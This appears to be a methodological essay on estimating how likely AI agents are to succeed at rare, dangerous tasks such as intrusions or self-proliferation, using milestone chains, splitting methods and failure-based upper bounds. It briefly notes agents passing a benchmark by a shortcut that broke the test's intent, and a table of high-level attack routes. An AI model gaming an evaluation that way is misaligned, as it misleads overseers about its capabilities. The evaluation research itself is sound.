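ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior run by the nonprofit MITRE, does not assume that attacks follow a fixed sequence. It sorts behavior into tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). One tactic is persistence, or keeping access to a system. An attacker can achieve it by scheduling a task that restarts the malware or by changing the software that runs before the operating system loads.

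A tactic thus works like the output of an OR-gate, with techniques as its inputs. The list of inputs is never complete, because ATT&CK documents observed behavior rather than every possible attack. ATT&CK also has no AND-gate joining the tactics. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order and might not all occur in a single intrusion. An evaluator who multiplies the success rates for each tactic is assuming that every tactic must occur, which MITRE explicitly rejects.

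The number of tactics also depends on how MITRE classifies behavior. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics for company networks in the October 2026 version. The April *Updates* (2026) reports that MITRE split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the count without giving attackers another obstacle.

In *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols designed a "unified kill chain" for analyzing and comparing attacks. Microsoft describes it as a combination of ATT&CK and the older chain, with 18 stages. More stages allow a more detailed description of an attack, but if an evaluator treats all 18 as compulsory, there are more stages that an attack could bypass.

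*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses both the kill chain and ATT&CK to choose tests of AI models. It looks for "bottlenecks" in seven common types of attack, meaning stages that are costly or difficult for the attacker. This helps find where AI could make attacks much cheaper, but it does not identify required states. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, yet an attacker with a stolen password may not need one. The attacker in the file example does need a login page, even if it takes only a minute to find.

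### Which phases work as required states

Redefining a phase as a state removes some ways to bypass it, but the state may still be avoidable. The table shows whether an agent that starts outside a company and wants a copy of a protected file can avoid the state for each phase.

| Phase | Restated as a state | A route that avoids the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Knows which company holds the file | Attack every server with a certain flaw, copy everything and search it later |
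| Weaponization | Holds a working payload | Log in with a stolen password |
| Delivery | Has a connection into the company's network | Steal the file from a supplier that also has a copy |
| Exploitation | Can run its own code on a company machine | Log in to the web portal and download the file |
| Installation | Has access that survives a restart | Copy the file in a single session |
| Command and control | Can send commands to a machine in the network | Use malware that finds the file and sends it out by itself |
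| Actions on objectives | Has a copy of the file | None, because this is the goal |

Only the last state is required, and it is useless as a milestone. The evaluator could combine several phases into a broader state that every route in the table passes through, such as "controls an account, a program or a person with private access to the file". But that state is close to the goal, and an agent that found a copy of the file on a public website would still bypass it.

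The answers depend on the task. If a simulated network has no suppliers and only one copy of the file, a connection into the network is unavoidable. On the Zero Energy range, the broad state "can reach the protected internal services" restated delivery and covered even the unplanned route.

A different goal can also make a phase matter more. Suppose the agent has to control a server for most of a month, and the server restarts every week. The agent could do without access that survives a restart by breaking in again each time. But it must have either that access or a way to break in again, and it can reach this state in the first week, long before it reaches the goal.

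## When multiplying stage success rates gives the right answer

Multiplying the success rates of a task's stages gives the exact probability of success if three conditions hold:

1. Every successful run reaches every milestone, so there is no bypass.
2. Successful runs reach the milestones in the evaluator's order.
3. The evaluator measures each stage from the states in which agents actually arrive there, in the right proportions.

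The task determines whether milestones can be bypassed and whether their order is fixed, but the starting states depend on how the evaluator runs the trials. Multiplying stage success rates can therefore give a wrong answer even when the milestones are perfectly chosen.

### The exact case

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 full runs at a task with two milestones and a goal. The first milestone is reached in 200 runs, the second in 20 of those, and the goal in 1 of those 20. The product of the stage rates is

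$$\frac{200}{1000}\times\frac{20}{200}\times\frac{1}{20} = 0.2\times 0.1\times 0.05 = 0.001$$

which is the share of runs that succeed. The 200 and the 20 each appear once above and once below the line, so they cancel.

The same thing happens in general. Let $M_k$ be the event that a run reaches milestone $k$, with $M_n$ as the goal, and suppose that no run reaches a milestone without having reached the one before. Then "$M_k$ and $M_{k-1}$" is the same event as $M_k$, so the conditional probability $P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$ equals $P(M_k)/P(M_{k-1})$, and

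$$P(M_1)\times\frac{P(M_2)}{P(M_1)}\times\dots\times\frac{P(M_n)}{P(M_{n-1})} = P(M_n)$$

Mathematicians describe such events as nested, because each one lies inside the one before it.

Milestones that every success requires may not be nested if agents can reach them in different orders. Suppose copying a file requires a password and a one-time code, and any agent with both will copy it. In 1,000 runs, 90 agents get the password first, and 20 of these go on to get the code. Another 10 agents get the code first and then the password. The true success rate is 3%, but a chain that counts only agents who get the password first gives 90/1000 × 20/90, or 2%.

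Cumulative milestones solve this problem. If the milestones are "has held a password" and "has held both a password and a code", 100 runs reach the first and 30 reach the second, whichever item the agent gets first, and the product is 3%. Some of the second stage's prepared starts then have to give the agent a code as well as a password. If the agent had only a password in every prepared start, the second rate would be 20/90 instead of 30/100, and the product would be 2.2%.

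Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords as a task without a fixed order. The milestones could be "has 10 correct answers" and "has 20 correct answers", since a solver must reach the first before the second, whatever order they answer the clues in.

### The size of the error from a bypass

Now suppose that nine more of the original 1,000 runs reach the goal, all by a route that passes the first milestone but skips the second. The counts along the chain are still 200, 20 and 1, so the chained estimate is still 0.001. But the bypass adds 0.009 to the true probability, since 10 runs in 1,000 now succeed. The true probability is therefore 0.01, and the estimate is ten times too low.

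To get a general formula, let $M$ mean that a run passes all the milestones in order. If the evaluator measures every stage correctly, the chained estimate equals $P(\text{goal and } M)$. This leaves out only the bypasses, a share $b$ of all successes, so it is $(1-b)\,P(\text{goal})$, and therefore

$$P(\text{goal}) = \frac{\text{chained estimate}}{1-b}$$

In the example $b$ is 0.9, which gives the factor of ten.

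| Bypass share | True probability divided by chained estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A bypass's success rate has to be compared with the product of the stage rates. If the stage rates are 5% to 20% and their product is 0.1%, a bypass that works in 0.9% of runs succeeds nine times as often as the full chain, even though its rate is lower than that of any single stage. Every extra stage makes the product smaller, so in a long chain even a very unlikely bypass can account for most of the successes.

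Extra milestones also give the agent more to skip. If 30% of successes skip one milestone and a different 30% skip another, the bypass share is 60% and the true value is 2.5 times the estimate. This underestimate works against the precision gained by adding stages.

More trials don't help, because they only make the 0.001 more precise. The formula isn't much use as a correction either, because the evaluator would have to know $b$. Estimating $b$ directly takes a reasonable number of successful full runs, and an evaluator who has those can estimate the success rate from them without milestones.

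### The state in which the agent arrives

Agents can reach the same milestone in different conditions. Suppose that the milestone is "has access to the company's network", and that 80% of the agents that reach it have an ordinary employee's account (state A) while 20% have an administrator's account (state B). From A, an agent completes the next stage with probability 0.1, and from B with probability 0.5. The correct stage rate is the average over arrivals:

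$$0.8\times 0.1 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.18$$

An evaluator who tests only from A gets 0.1, which is 44% too low. Testing only from B gives 0.5, nearly three times the correct value. Dividing the tests equally between A and B gives 0.3.

*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) calls the mix of states in which runs arrive at a stage the "entrance distribution". This mix changes from one stage to the next. Of every 100 agents that get into the network, 8 complete the next stage from A and 10 from B, so administrators are now the majority. If one more stage has the same success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, then 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 of the original 100 complete both stages. An evaluator who uses the 80:20 mix for both stages estimates 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3.2 in 100, and one who tests only from A estimates 1 in 100.

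The error arises because "has access to the network" leaves out something that affects later success. A milestone's description is complete if, once we know the agent has reached a state that fits it, nothing else about the run's past changes the agent's chances from there. This is the Markov property, and "has administrator access" comes closer to satisfying it than "has access" does.

A complete description of a language model agent's state is very long. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that the model samples each token, or piece of text, from a distribution that depends on everything it has written so far. The state therefore includes the agent's whole transcript. It also includes the files on the agent's machine, its remaining time and money, and anything the defenders have noticed.

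Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example of what a prepared start can leave out, in which a hidden factor, fixed at the start, decides whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For instance, one in ten simulated networks might have its firewall switched off. If the evaluator sets up a new network for each trial, the agent passes each of two stages 10% of the time, and the product is 1%. But in a full run, an agent that passes the first stage must be in a network with its firewall off, so it always passes the second, and the true success rate is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that results from prepared states carry over to the states agents reach in real use, and they note that the stage tests do not check it.

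A prepared start can make the next stage too hard by leaving out what the agent learned on its way in, or too easy by leaving out an alarm it set off or money it spent. The error from an overly easy start can cancel the error from a bypass, so a chained estimate may agree with full runs even though both the milestones and the starts are wrong.

### Starting from states the agent has reached

The evaluator can avoid this bias by saving the complete state of each run that reaches a milestone and starting the next stage from those saved states. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that the product of the measured rates is then unbiased. The stages are not independent, because they share some of their history. But each new trial starts from a state drawn from the correct entrance distribution, so on average the new stage still multiplies the estimate by the correct rate.

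The proof is about the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but a single repetition may depend on very few saved states. If 5 of 100 runs pass the first stage, all the second-stage trials start from those five states, which may not include an important kind of arrival. L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend using the saved states equally often, such as 20 times each for 100 trials, instead of drawing them at random. This reduces the noise but does not add the missing kinds of arrival.

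Saving a state is fairly easy if the agent works inside a simulated network, where the evaluator can copy the machines and the transcript. It is much harder if the agent has sent messages to real people or opened accounts with real companies, because the evaluator can't undo the effects of a message someone has already read.

### Repairing a chain that has a bypass

The simplest fix is to delete the milestone that agents can skip. In the earlier example, all ten successful runs passed the first milestone. Without the second milestone, the stage success rates are 200/1000 and 10/200, and their product is the correct 0.01. The drawback is that the merged stage is longer and has a lower success rate than most of the stages it replaces. If agents can skip every milestone, deleting them all leaves only full runs to measure.

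A disjunctive milestone keeps a stage that some runs bypass by also counting the alternative route. In the file server example from the beginning, 150 of 1,000 runs got a working password and 30 of those copied the file, while 10 other runs copied it through a software flaw. Suppose 20 runs, including those 10, had a working exploit for the flaw, and none of the 20 had a password. The milestone "holds a working password or a working exploit" then has a rate of 170/1000, the next stage has a rate of 40/170, and the product is the correct 4%.

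However, the chance of completing the second stage is 20% after arriving with a password and 50% after arriving with an exploit. An evaluator who widens the milestone but still starts every second-stage trial with a password gets 0.17 × 0.2, or 3.4%. A disjunctive milestone therefore needs separate starting states for each alternative, weighted by how often runs reach the milestone that way. It also helps only with alternatives that the evaluator knows about.

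The evaluator can also build a separate chain for each route and add the results. The password chain gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% and the exploit chain gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, for a total of 4%. Adding is correct because no run counts as a success on both chains. If some agents could use both routes, the evaluator would have to assign each successful run to one of them, for example the one that first got the agent the file.

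This matters most when the evaluator tells the agent which route to take. Suppose the agent copies the file in 30% of runs when told to use phishing and in 20% when told to use the flaw. These rates sum to 50%, but an agent that picks one route at random and sticks with it succeeds in 25% of runs. If it tries the flaw whenever phishing fails, and the two attempts are independent, it succeeds in 30% + 70% × 20% = 44% of runs. With rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, the overlap between routes would be negligible, but an agent that picks one at random and sticks with it would still succeed at only half the summed rate. The sum can also be too low if work on one route helps with the other.

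The number of separate chains also grows quickly with the number of stages. A task with three stages and two ways through each has eight routes, and each route needs its own trials. Three disjunctive milestones would still make one chain.

The last option is to leave the chain as it is and add an explicit term for the bypasses:

$$P(\text{goal}) = \text{chained estimate} + P(\text{goal and not } M)$$

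The evaluator estimates the second term from full runs by counting the successes that skipped a milestone. This is the only one of these repairs that can find a route nobody thought of without removing any milestones, but it requires full runs, which the milestones were supposed to make unnecessary. In the example with a bypass worth 0.009, a thousand full runs would show about nine such successes, give or take three. If a hundred full runs show no bypass, the evaluator still can't set the term to zero, because a bypass that succeeds in 3% of runs would go unseen in about one in twenty sets of a hundred.

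### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Engineers and physicists can avoid most of these repairs by defining a numerical score for how close a system is to the rare event and using thresholds on that score as the stages, instead of listing milestones. One such method, multilevel splitting, goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that it came from nuclear physics, where researchers use it to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Others have used it to estimate how often two aircraft come too close to each other.

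The method works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is at least $\ell$ whenever the rare event happens, and some lower thresholds $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots < \ell$.
2. Simulate many runs from the start and record what fraction reaches $\ell_1$ before the run ends.
3. Make copies of the runs that got there, at the moment they arrived, and continue each copy with fresh randomness.
4. Record what fraction of the copies reaches $\ell_2$, and repeat until the last threshold.
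5. Multiply the fractions.

The levels are nested by construction. A run passes a threshold when its highest score so far reaches it, so any run that reaches 30 has also passed 10 and 20, even if its score jumped there from 5. A run that reaches the goal has therefore passed every threshold, whichever route it took, and the thresholds have only one possible order. Copying each run when it reaches a threshold also gives the right entry states, provided that the copy includes everything that affects the rest of the run.

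Subset simulation uses the same idea for problems such as whether a structure will fail under a random load. Suppose a beam breaks at a stress of 100. The evaluator first estimates the chance of a stress above 60, then the chance of more than 80 given more than 60, and then the chance of more than 100 given more than 80. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) describes this as relaxing the critical threshold to find a sequence of less rare events. The method chooses the thresholds during the simulation so that each step has a convenient probability.

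Splitting and subset simulation differ in how they produce samples beyond each threshold. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), splitting continues copies of the successful runs, whereas subset simulation uses successful samples as seeds for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to them. Højmark and colleagues compare DeepMind's milestone method to subset simulation. Their own version is closer to splitting because it draws starting states from the agent's successful runs.

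Multiplying stage success rates can give a much more precise estimate than direct simulation. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider an event with probability $10^{-20}$, divided into 20 stages with a success rate of 1 in 10 each. If the stages are assumed to be independent, which is a simplification, 1,000 trials per stage give an estimate with a typical error of about 42%. Direct simulation with 1,000 runs would almost certainly never record the event. They report that the most efficient success rate per stage in this simplified setting is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. For an event with a probability of 1 in 400, this rate implies about three stages.

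### What a poor score does

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that a version of splitting that picks its thresholds during the run is unbiased for any score, as long as the goal lies above the top threshold. With a poor score, almost every individual run can still give a wrong answer.

Researchers simulated a particle that starts in one valley and very rarely crosses to another, through either an upper or a lower channel. At one setting, the true probability of crossing was about 1.7 in a billion, and the upper channel accounted for about 70% of it. They repeated the estimate two million times with each of several scores. When the score was distance from the starting valley, about half of the estimates that found any crossing found only the upper channel, and about half only the lower. Both kinds averaged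 close to the true value.

With horizontal position as the score, 98% of runs found only the lower channel, and their estimates averaged 0.55 in a billion, a third of the true value. Fewer than one in a thousand found only the upper channel, but their estimates averaged 2,300 in a billion. The overall average was roughly right only because of these few huge estimates. A researcher who made ten estimates would most likely get ten similar numbers, all about a third of the true value. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias", and it looks just like the error caused by a bypass.

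Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese explain how this happens in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*. In their example, most runs reach an intermediate threshold in a region from which the goal is very hard or impossible to reach. A few reach it in another region, from which success is likely, but the simulation spends nearly all its effort on copies from the first region. They conclude that under the best score, all states at a threshold have the same chance of reaching the next one. The employee and the administrator in the network example should therefore have different scores, because their chances are 0.1 and 0.5.

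The ideal score is the committor, the probability of eventual success from the current state. Its value at the starting state is the number the evaluator wants, so finding it is as hard as the original problem, as Garvels and colleagues note. A rough estimate can still help. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor from data and uses the result as the score, which can make splitting more precise than a score chosen by hand.

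Bréhier and colleagues recommend running the method with several scores until their confidence intervals overlap. An evaluator of agents could do the same with two sets of milestones. If the resulting estimates disagreed, at least one set would be flawed, although two sets that share a flaw could produce estimates that agree but are wrong.

### A progress score for agents

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models where a score is easy to define. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to the severity of a model's responses, with each level containing the responses above a higher severity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance, between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, that a small model's top choice for the next token is a particular token. The paper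 applies splitting to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The samples come from a fitted approximation of the activations that real inputs produce, so, as in the prepared-start problem, the result is unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

A long agent task has no such ready-made score. "The agent deleted important data" is either true or false, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that a yes-or-no outcome gives a search no guidance before the event happens. A useful score must be informative partway through a run, even if the run ends in failure. Calculating the ideal score exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about $10^{47}$ possible continuations for an output of only ten tokens. Learning a score from ordinary runs is also difficult when only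 one run in a million succeeds, because a million runs would yield about one positive example.

An evaluator could settle for a rougher score, such as the number of machines the agent controls or the most powerful account it holds. To be useful for splitting, the score would have to meet several requirements:

- The evaluator can calculate it from the current state, whatever route the agent took.
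- Reaching the goal always gives the highest score.
- It usually rises well before the agent succeeds.
- Agents with equal scores have similar chances of success.
- The evaluator can save and restart a run at any score.

Existing milestones are easy to turn into a score by counting how many the agent has reached and awarding full marks for the goal itself. Under this score, the nine runs that skip the second milestone in the 1,000-run example pass its threshold when they reach the goal. The stage rates become 200/1000, 29/200 and 10/29, and their product is the correct success rate of 0.01.

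But the bypass is still a rare jump within one stage. Only 9 agents in 200 take it from the first milestone, and the evaluator has to run each trial to the end to see whether it happens. With the ten trials per milestone that DeepMind used, there is a 63% chance of seeing no bypass. To make the bypass easier to measure, the score would have to rise while the agent is still partway along it. That requires some idea of what progress on an unplanned route looks like.

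A score that counts milestones also produces many ties, which can cause errors in methods that set their thresholds automatically. At each step, these methods discard the lowest-scoring runs and replace them with copies of better ones. Bréhier and colleagues tested a faulty version that always discarded a fixed number of runs, even when more runs than that tied for last place. In one test, it underestimated the probability by a factor of nearly 100.

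## What failures at every milestone can prove

If an agent fails every trial at even one milestone, the chained estimate is zero. The true probability of success may still be well above zero, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing a milestone fails ten trials in a row about 60% of the time. An evaluator can instead use the failures to calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate that remains plausible.

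### An upper bound from failures alone

An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent trial fails all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. For ten trials this is about 0.1% if $p$ is 50%, and 11% if $p$ is 20%. Ten failures therefore make a 50% success rate very implausible, but not a 20% one.

The evaluator picks a cutoff $\alpha$ and finds the rate at which $n$ failures in a row have exactly that probability. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula:

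$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 97.5% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.025, and ten failures give a bound of 30.8%. The confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound below it in at most 2.5% of repeated experiments. It does not mean there is a 97.5% chance that this agent's true rate is below 30.8%, because that probability would also depend on what we believed before the test.

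Carter and Woolson, writing for small medical trials, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also get a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but they cannot conclude that the treatment prevents hearing loss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is at most 0.57%. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59% of the time.

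### Four milestones with ten failures each

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyze a published "clean sheet", their term for a record in which every trial failed. It comes from "Implement paper", a DeepMind self-proliferation task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone.

Multiplying four separate bounds of 30.8% would give 0.9%. This is needlessly high, because if all four rates were 30.8%, the chance of forty failures would be about 1 in 2.6 million. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore treat the forty trials as a single record and keep every combination of rates for which

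$$\big[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)\big]^{10} \ge 0.025$$

Among these combinations, the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ is largest when the four rates are equal. For example, if two of the rates are 15%, the other two can be only about 2.2% each, and the product is 0.001%. With equal rates,

$$p = 1-0.025^{1/40} \approx 0.0881, \qquad p^4 \approx 0.00006$$

The upper bound on the success rate of one full attempt is therefore about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,600. DeepMind's bound was just under 1 in 2,700. It came from a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, so the two bounds mean different things and need not match.

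Suppose the evaluator had instead used the forty trials for full runs, and all of them had failed. The upper bound on the agent's success rate for the whole task would be $1-0.025^{1/40}$, or 8.8%. The milestone calculation applies the same 8.8% bound to each of four steps that must all succeed, and multiplying these together gives a bound that is lower by a factor of about 1,500.

The agent failed forty times in each case, so the gain comes from the evaluator's claim that the agent must pass all four milestones, which none of the forty trials tests. The gain also requires that no hidden cause makes the stages succeed together.

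If the agent can skip a milestone, its failures there no longer count. The table shows the bound from the same record when only some milestones are required. It assumes that the measured rates still apply to agents that skip the others.

| Required milestones | Failures that count | Upper bound on one full attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 31% |
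| 0 | 0 | none |

If only one milestone had been required, the evaluator would have learned more from forty full runs. An evaluator who knew in advance that two milestones were required could have given each twenty trials, for a bound of 0.8%.

### When a bypass is possible

If the evaluator cannot exclude a bypass, its probability has to be added to the bound:

$$P(\text{goal}) \le 0.006\% + P(\text{success by a bypass})$$

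If a bypass works in 1% of full runs, the total is 1.006%.

Full runs can put an upper bound on the second term, but forty failed full runs only bring that bound down to 8.8%. Lowering it to 0.006% would take about 61,000 failed full runs, which would cost about $10 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range.

The alternative is an argument that no bypass exists, such as a proof from a list of the agent's possible actions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small probability can't be taken at face value when it rests on an argument that might be wrong. If $X$ is the unwanted event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

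$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total probability is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same can happen with milestones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the analysis missed a bypass, and that if it did, an agent would succeed through that bypass in 2% of runs. This adds 0.1%, about 17 times the original bound. The total is only a rough guide, since it combines a confidence bound with personal judgments. But to keep the added term below 0.006%, the evaluator would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the analysis missed no bypass.

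That standard is demanding. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. They recommend adding a second, independent argument, because both would then have to fail. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, which just meets the standard. Two analysts who work from the same network diagram could both miss a misconfigured router like the one on Zero Energy, so their arguments would not be independent.

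### Many attempts

A bound on one attempt may not say much about an attacker who keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore calculate the risk over a whole campaign, with a fixed budget of "charged attempts". Each charged attempt is one try at one milestone. The total risk depends on how much progress a failure erases:

- **Full reset:** A failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row.
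- **Full retention:** The agent keeps every milestone it has passed and tries the next one again, so it needs four successes in total.

They also cover cases in between, where the agent keeps its progress only at certain checkpoints.

With full reset and a budget of $B$ attempts, the four successes in a row can end on attempt 4 or any later one, so there are $B-3$ possible endings. Each has a probability of at most 0.006%, so the total risk is at most $(B-3)\times p^4$. This bound is just below 1% for 166 endings, or 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts.

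With full retention, the limit is 10 attempts. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone has a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in 10 attempts, and a 1.2% chance in 11. In 100 attempts, it has a 98% chance of completing the task. With full reset, the same agent has less than a 0.6% chance of completing the task in 100 attempts.

More testing also helps much less if the agent keeps its progress. The table shows how many attempts the agent can make while the total risk stays below 1%, again at 97.5% confidence.

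| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts with full reset | Attempts with full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

To show that the risk over a million attempts is below 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in total with full reset, but about 16 million with full retention. The evaluator therefore has to know how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. For example, an intruder who loses access to a network may still have a stolen password that works.

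The risk from a bypass also accumulates over a campaign. With full reset, the record implies a risk below 1% over 166 complete runs from the start, but a bypass that worked in 0.1% of runs would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in those runs.

### Conditions for the campaign bounds

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' results depend on three conditions:

1. The agent passes the milestones in order and skips none, no alternative route exists, and failures erase progress as the chosen rule says.
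2. Every try at a milestone uses up one attempt from the budget.
3. After any possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate from the prepared start.

The agent may adapt, remember earlier attempts and get advice from a user, as long as the third condition holds. This condition is the exact form of the transport assumption. It fails if, for example, the agent learns enough from its first twenty attempts to do better on the next than it ever did in testing.

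Kaur shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a model behaves harmfully only in situations that are extremely rare in the test but very common in use, even a perfect test result puts no upper limit on the harm it could do in use.

### Hidden causes shared by several stages

The hidden-factor example of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows that it isn't enough for the third condition to hold on average. If a factor such as a switched-off firewall determines the outcome of every attempt and is present in a fraction $r$ of campaigns, the chained estimate for two milestones is $r^2$, but the true probability is $r$. A language model could behave similarly if it refused a harmful task in nine conversations out of ten and cooperated from start to finish in the tenth.

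With four milestones, the chained estimate would be $r^4$, but the true probability would still be $r$. If $r$ were 8.8%, forty separate trials would all fail 2.5% of the time, which is just often enough that the record doesn't rule out this value. The upper bound on the chance that one full attempt succeeds would therefore be 8.8% instead of 0.006%. The milestone trials would give no tighter a bound than forty full runs, even though every milestone was required.

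Software engineers have a bound that allows for shared causes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, use tests in which no component failed to limit the probability that a whole system fails. Their approximate bound is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest total number of tests on any set of components whose joint failure would bring down the system. To apply this to an agent, we treat passing a milestone as a component failure and reaching the goal as a system failure. If all four milestones are required, the only such set contains all four, so $N_{\min}$ is 40 and the bound is 9.2%. This is slightly higher than 8.8% because the formula is a cautious approximation.

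The 0.006% bound requires the necessity claim, but that claim is not sufficient. If the milestones are required but the stages may share a cause, the bound is about 9%. The milestone trials give no bound if the agent may be able to skip all four milestones.

Trials at the same milestone can also be too similar. If all ten begin from the same prepared start, one peculiarity of that start affects them all. Kaur uses a standard correction in which $n$ trials, in groups of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ within each group, are worth about

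$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.1, ten trials from one start are worth about five. Five failures at each milestone would give a bound of 0.08%, roughly 13 times higher than before. Kaur cautions that putting the corrected number into the usual formula is only an approximation. Several different prepared starts per milestone would reduce the problem.

An agent that never passes the first milestone leaves no successful runs to continue from, so a person has to build the starting states for the later milestones. States the agent had reached by itself would be even better, because a hand-built state may contain a mistake, such as a password that doesn't work, and then even a highly capable agent would fail all ten trials. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, the original failures are weak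 evidence that the agent lacks it.

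## How to write and check a milestone as a state

A chained estimate needs milestones that every success passes through, and evaluators rarely get such a milestone right on the first attempt. They can work toward one by drafting a condition, trying to break it and revising it:

1. Fix the success condition and the boundaries of the environment.
2. List the known routes.
3. Find what the routes have in common.
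4. Phrase this as a condition on what the agent holds or what is true of the system.
5. Write a check that ignores how the condition arose.
6. Look for a bypass.
7. If there is one, widen, split or drop the milestone.
8. Prepare starting states that reflect several routes.
9. Keep some full runs and count the bypasses.

### Credentials in a simulated network

An agent that has to tamper with a simulated company's payroll succeeds if the next payroll run sends money to an account the evaluator chose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls such a result an outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. For an AI travel agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight.

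The evaluator also has to decide where the agent starts, how long it has and which machines belong to the test, because these boundaries determine which routes count. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. In one kind of task, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed by contacting the server themselves from inside the test network, and success rates fell by 10% once the researchers blocked this.

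Blocking that shortcut was right because it was a flaw in the test. The misconfigured router on the Zero Energy range is different, because real companies misconfigure routers too. An evaluator who removes every surprising route gets a neater chain but may underestimate the danger. Pilot runs are a good way to find shortcuts early, as in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), but the evaluator still has to decide which ones a real attacker could use.

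The designer's own solution is only one route. To find others, the evaluator can ask several people to attempt the task separately, and can read records of earlier runs and reports of real attacks. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,148 simulated networks and had an AI attacker complete a route through each one, but they note that this does not rule out other routes.

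Suppose one tester gets a password by sending a payroll clerk a false message, and another finds a payroll password in a shared document. The milestone "Obtains a password by phishing a payroll clerk" would miss the second route. The milestones in *AutoPenBench* (2024) have a similar form, since they describe commands the agent must execute. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) rejected activity-based milestones for another reason: an agent can complete an activity, such as surveying a website, without learning anything useful.

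Both testers obtained a payroll password, so the next draft of the milestone is "holds a payroll password". But the password may have expired or belong to an account that can view records but not change them. Jiang and colleagues treat finding a credential and being able to log in with it as two separate capabilities, and they count a capability only after a probe confirms it. The evaluator therefore changes the milestone to "holds credentials that the payroll system accepts and that allow editing".

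Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Evaluators can test a milestone the same way, by having two people judge the same saved runs. They might disagree about an agent that has downloaded a thousand documents but has not opened the one that contains the password. Either answer works as long as the starting states prepared for the second stage match it. If the unopened document counts as reaching the milestone, some second-stage trials have to start with a thousand documents instead of a password.

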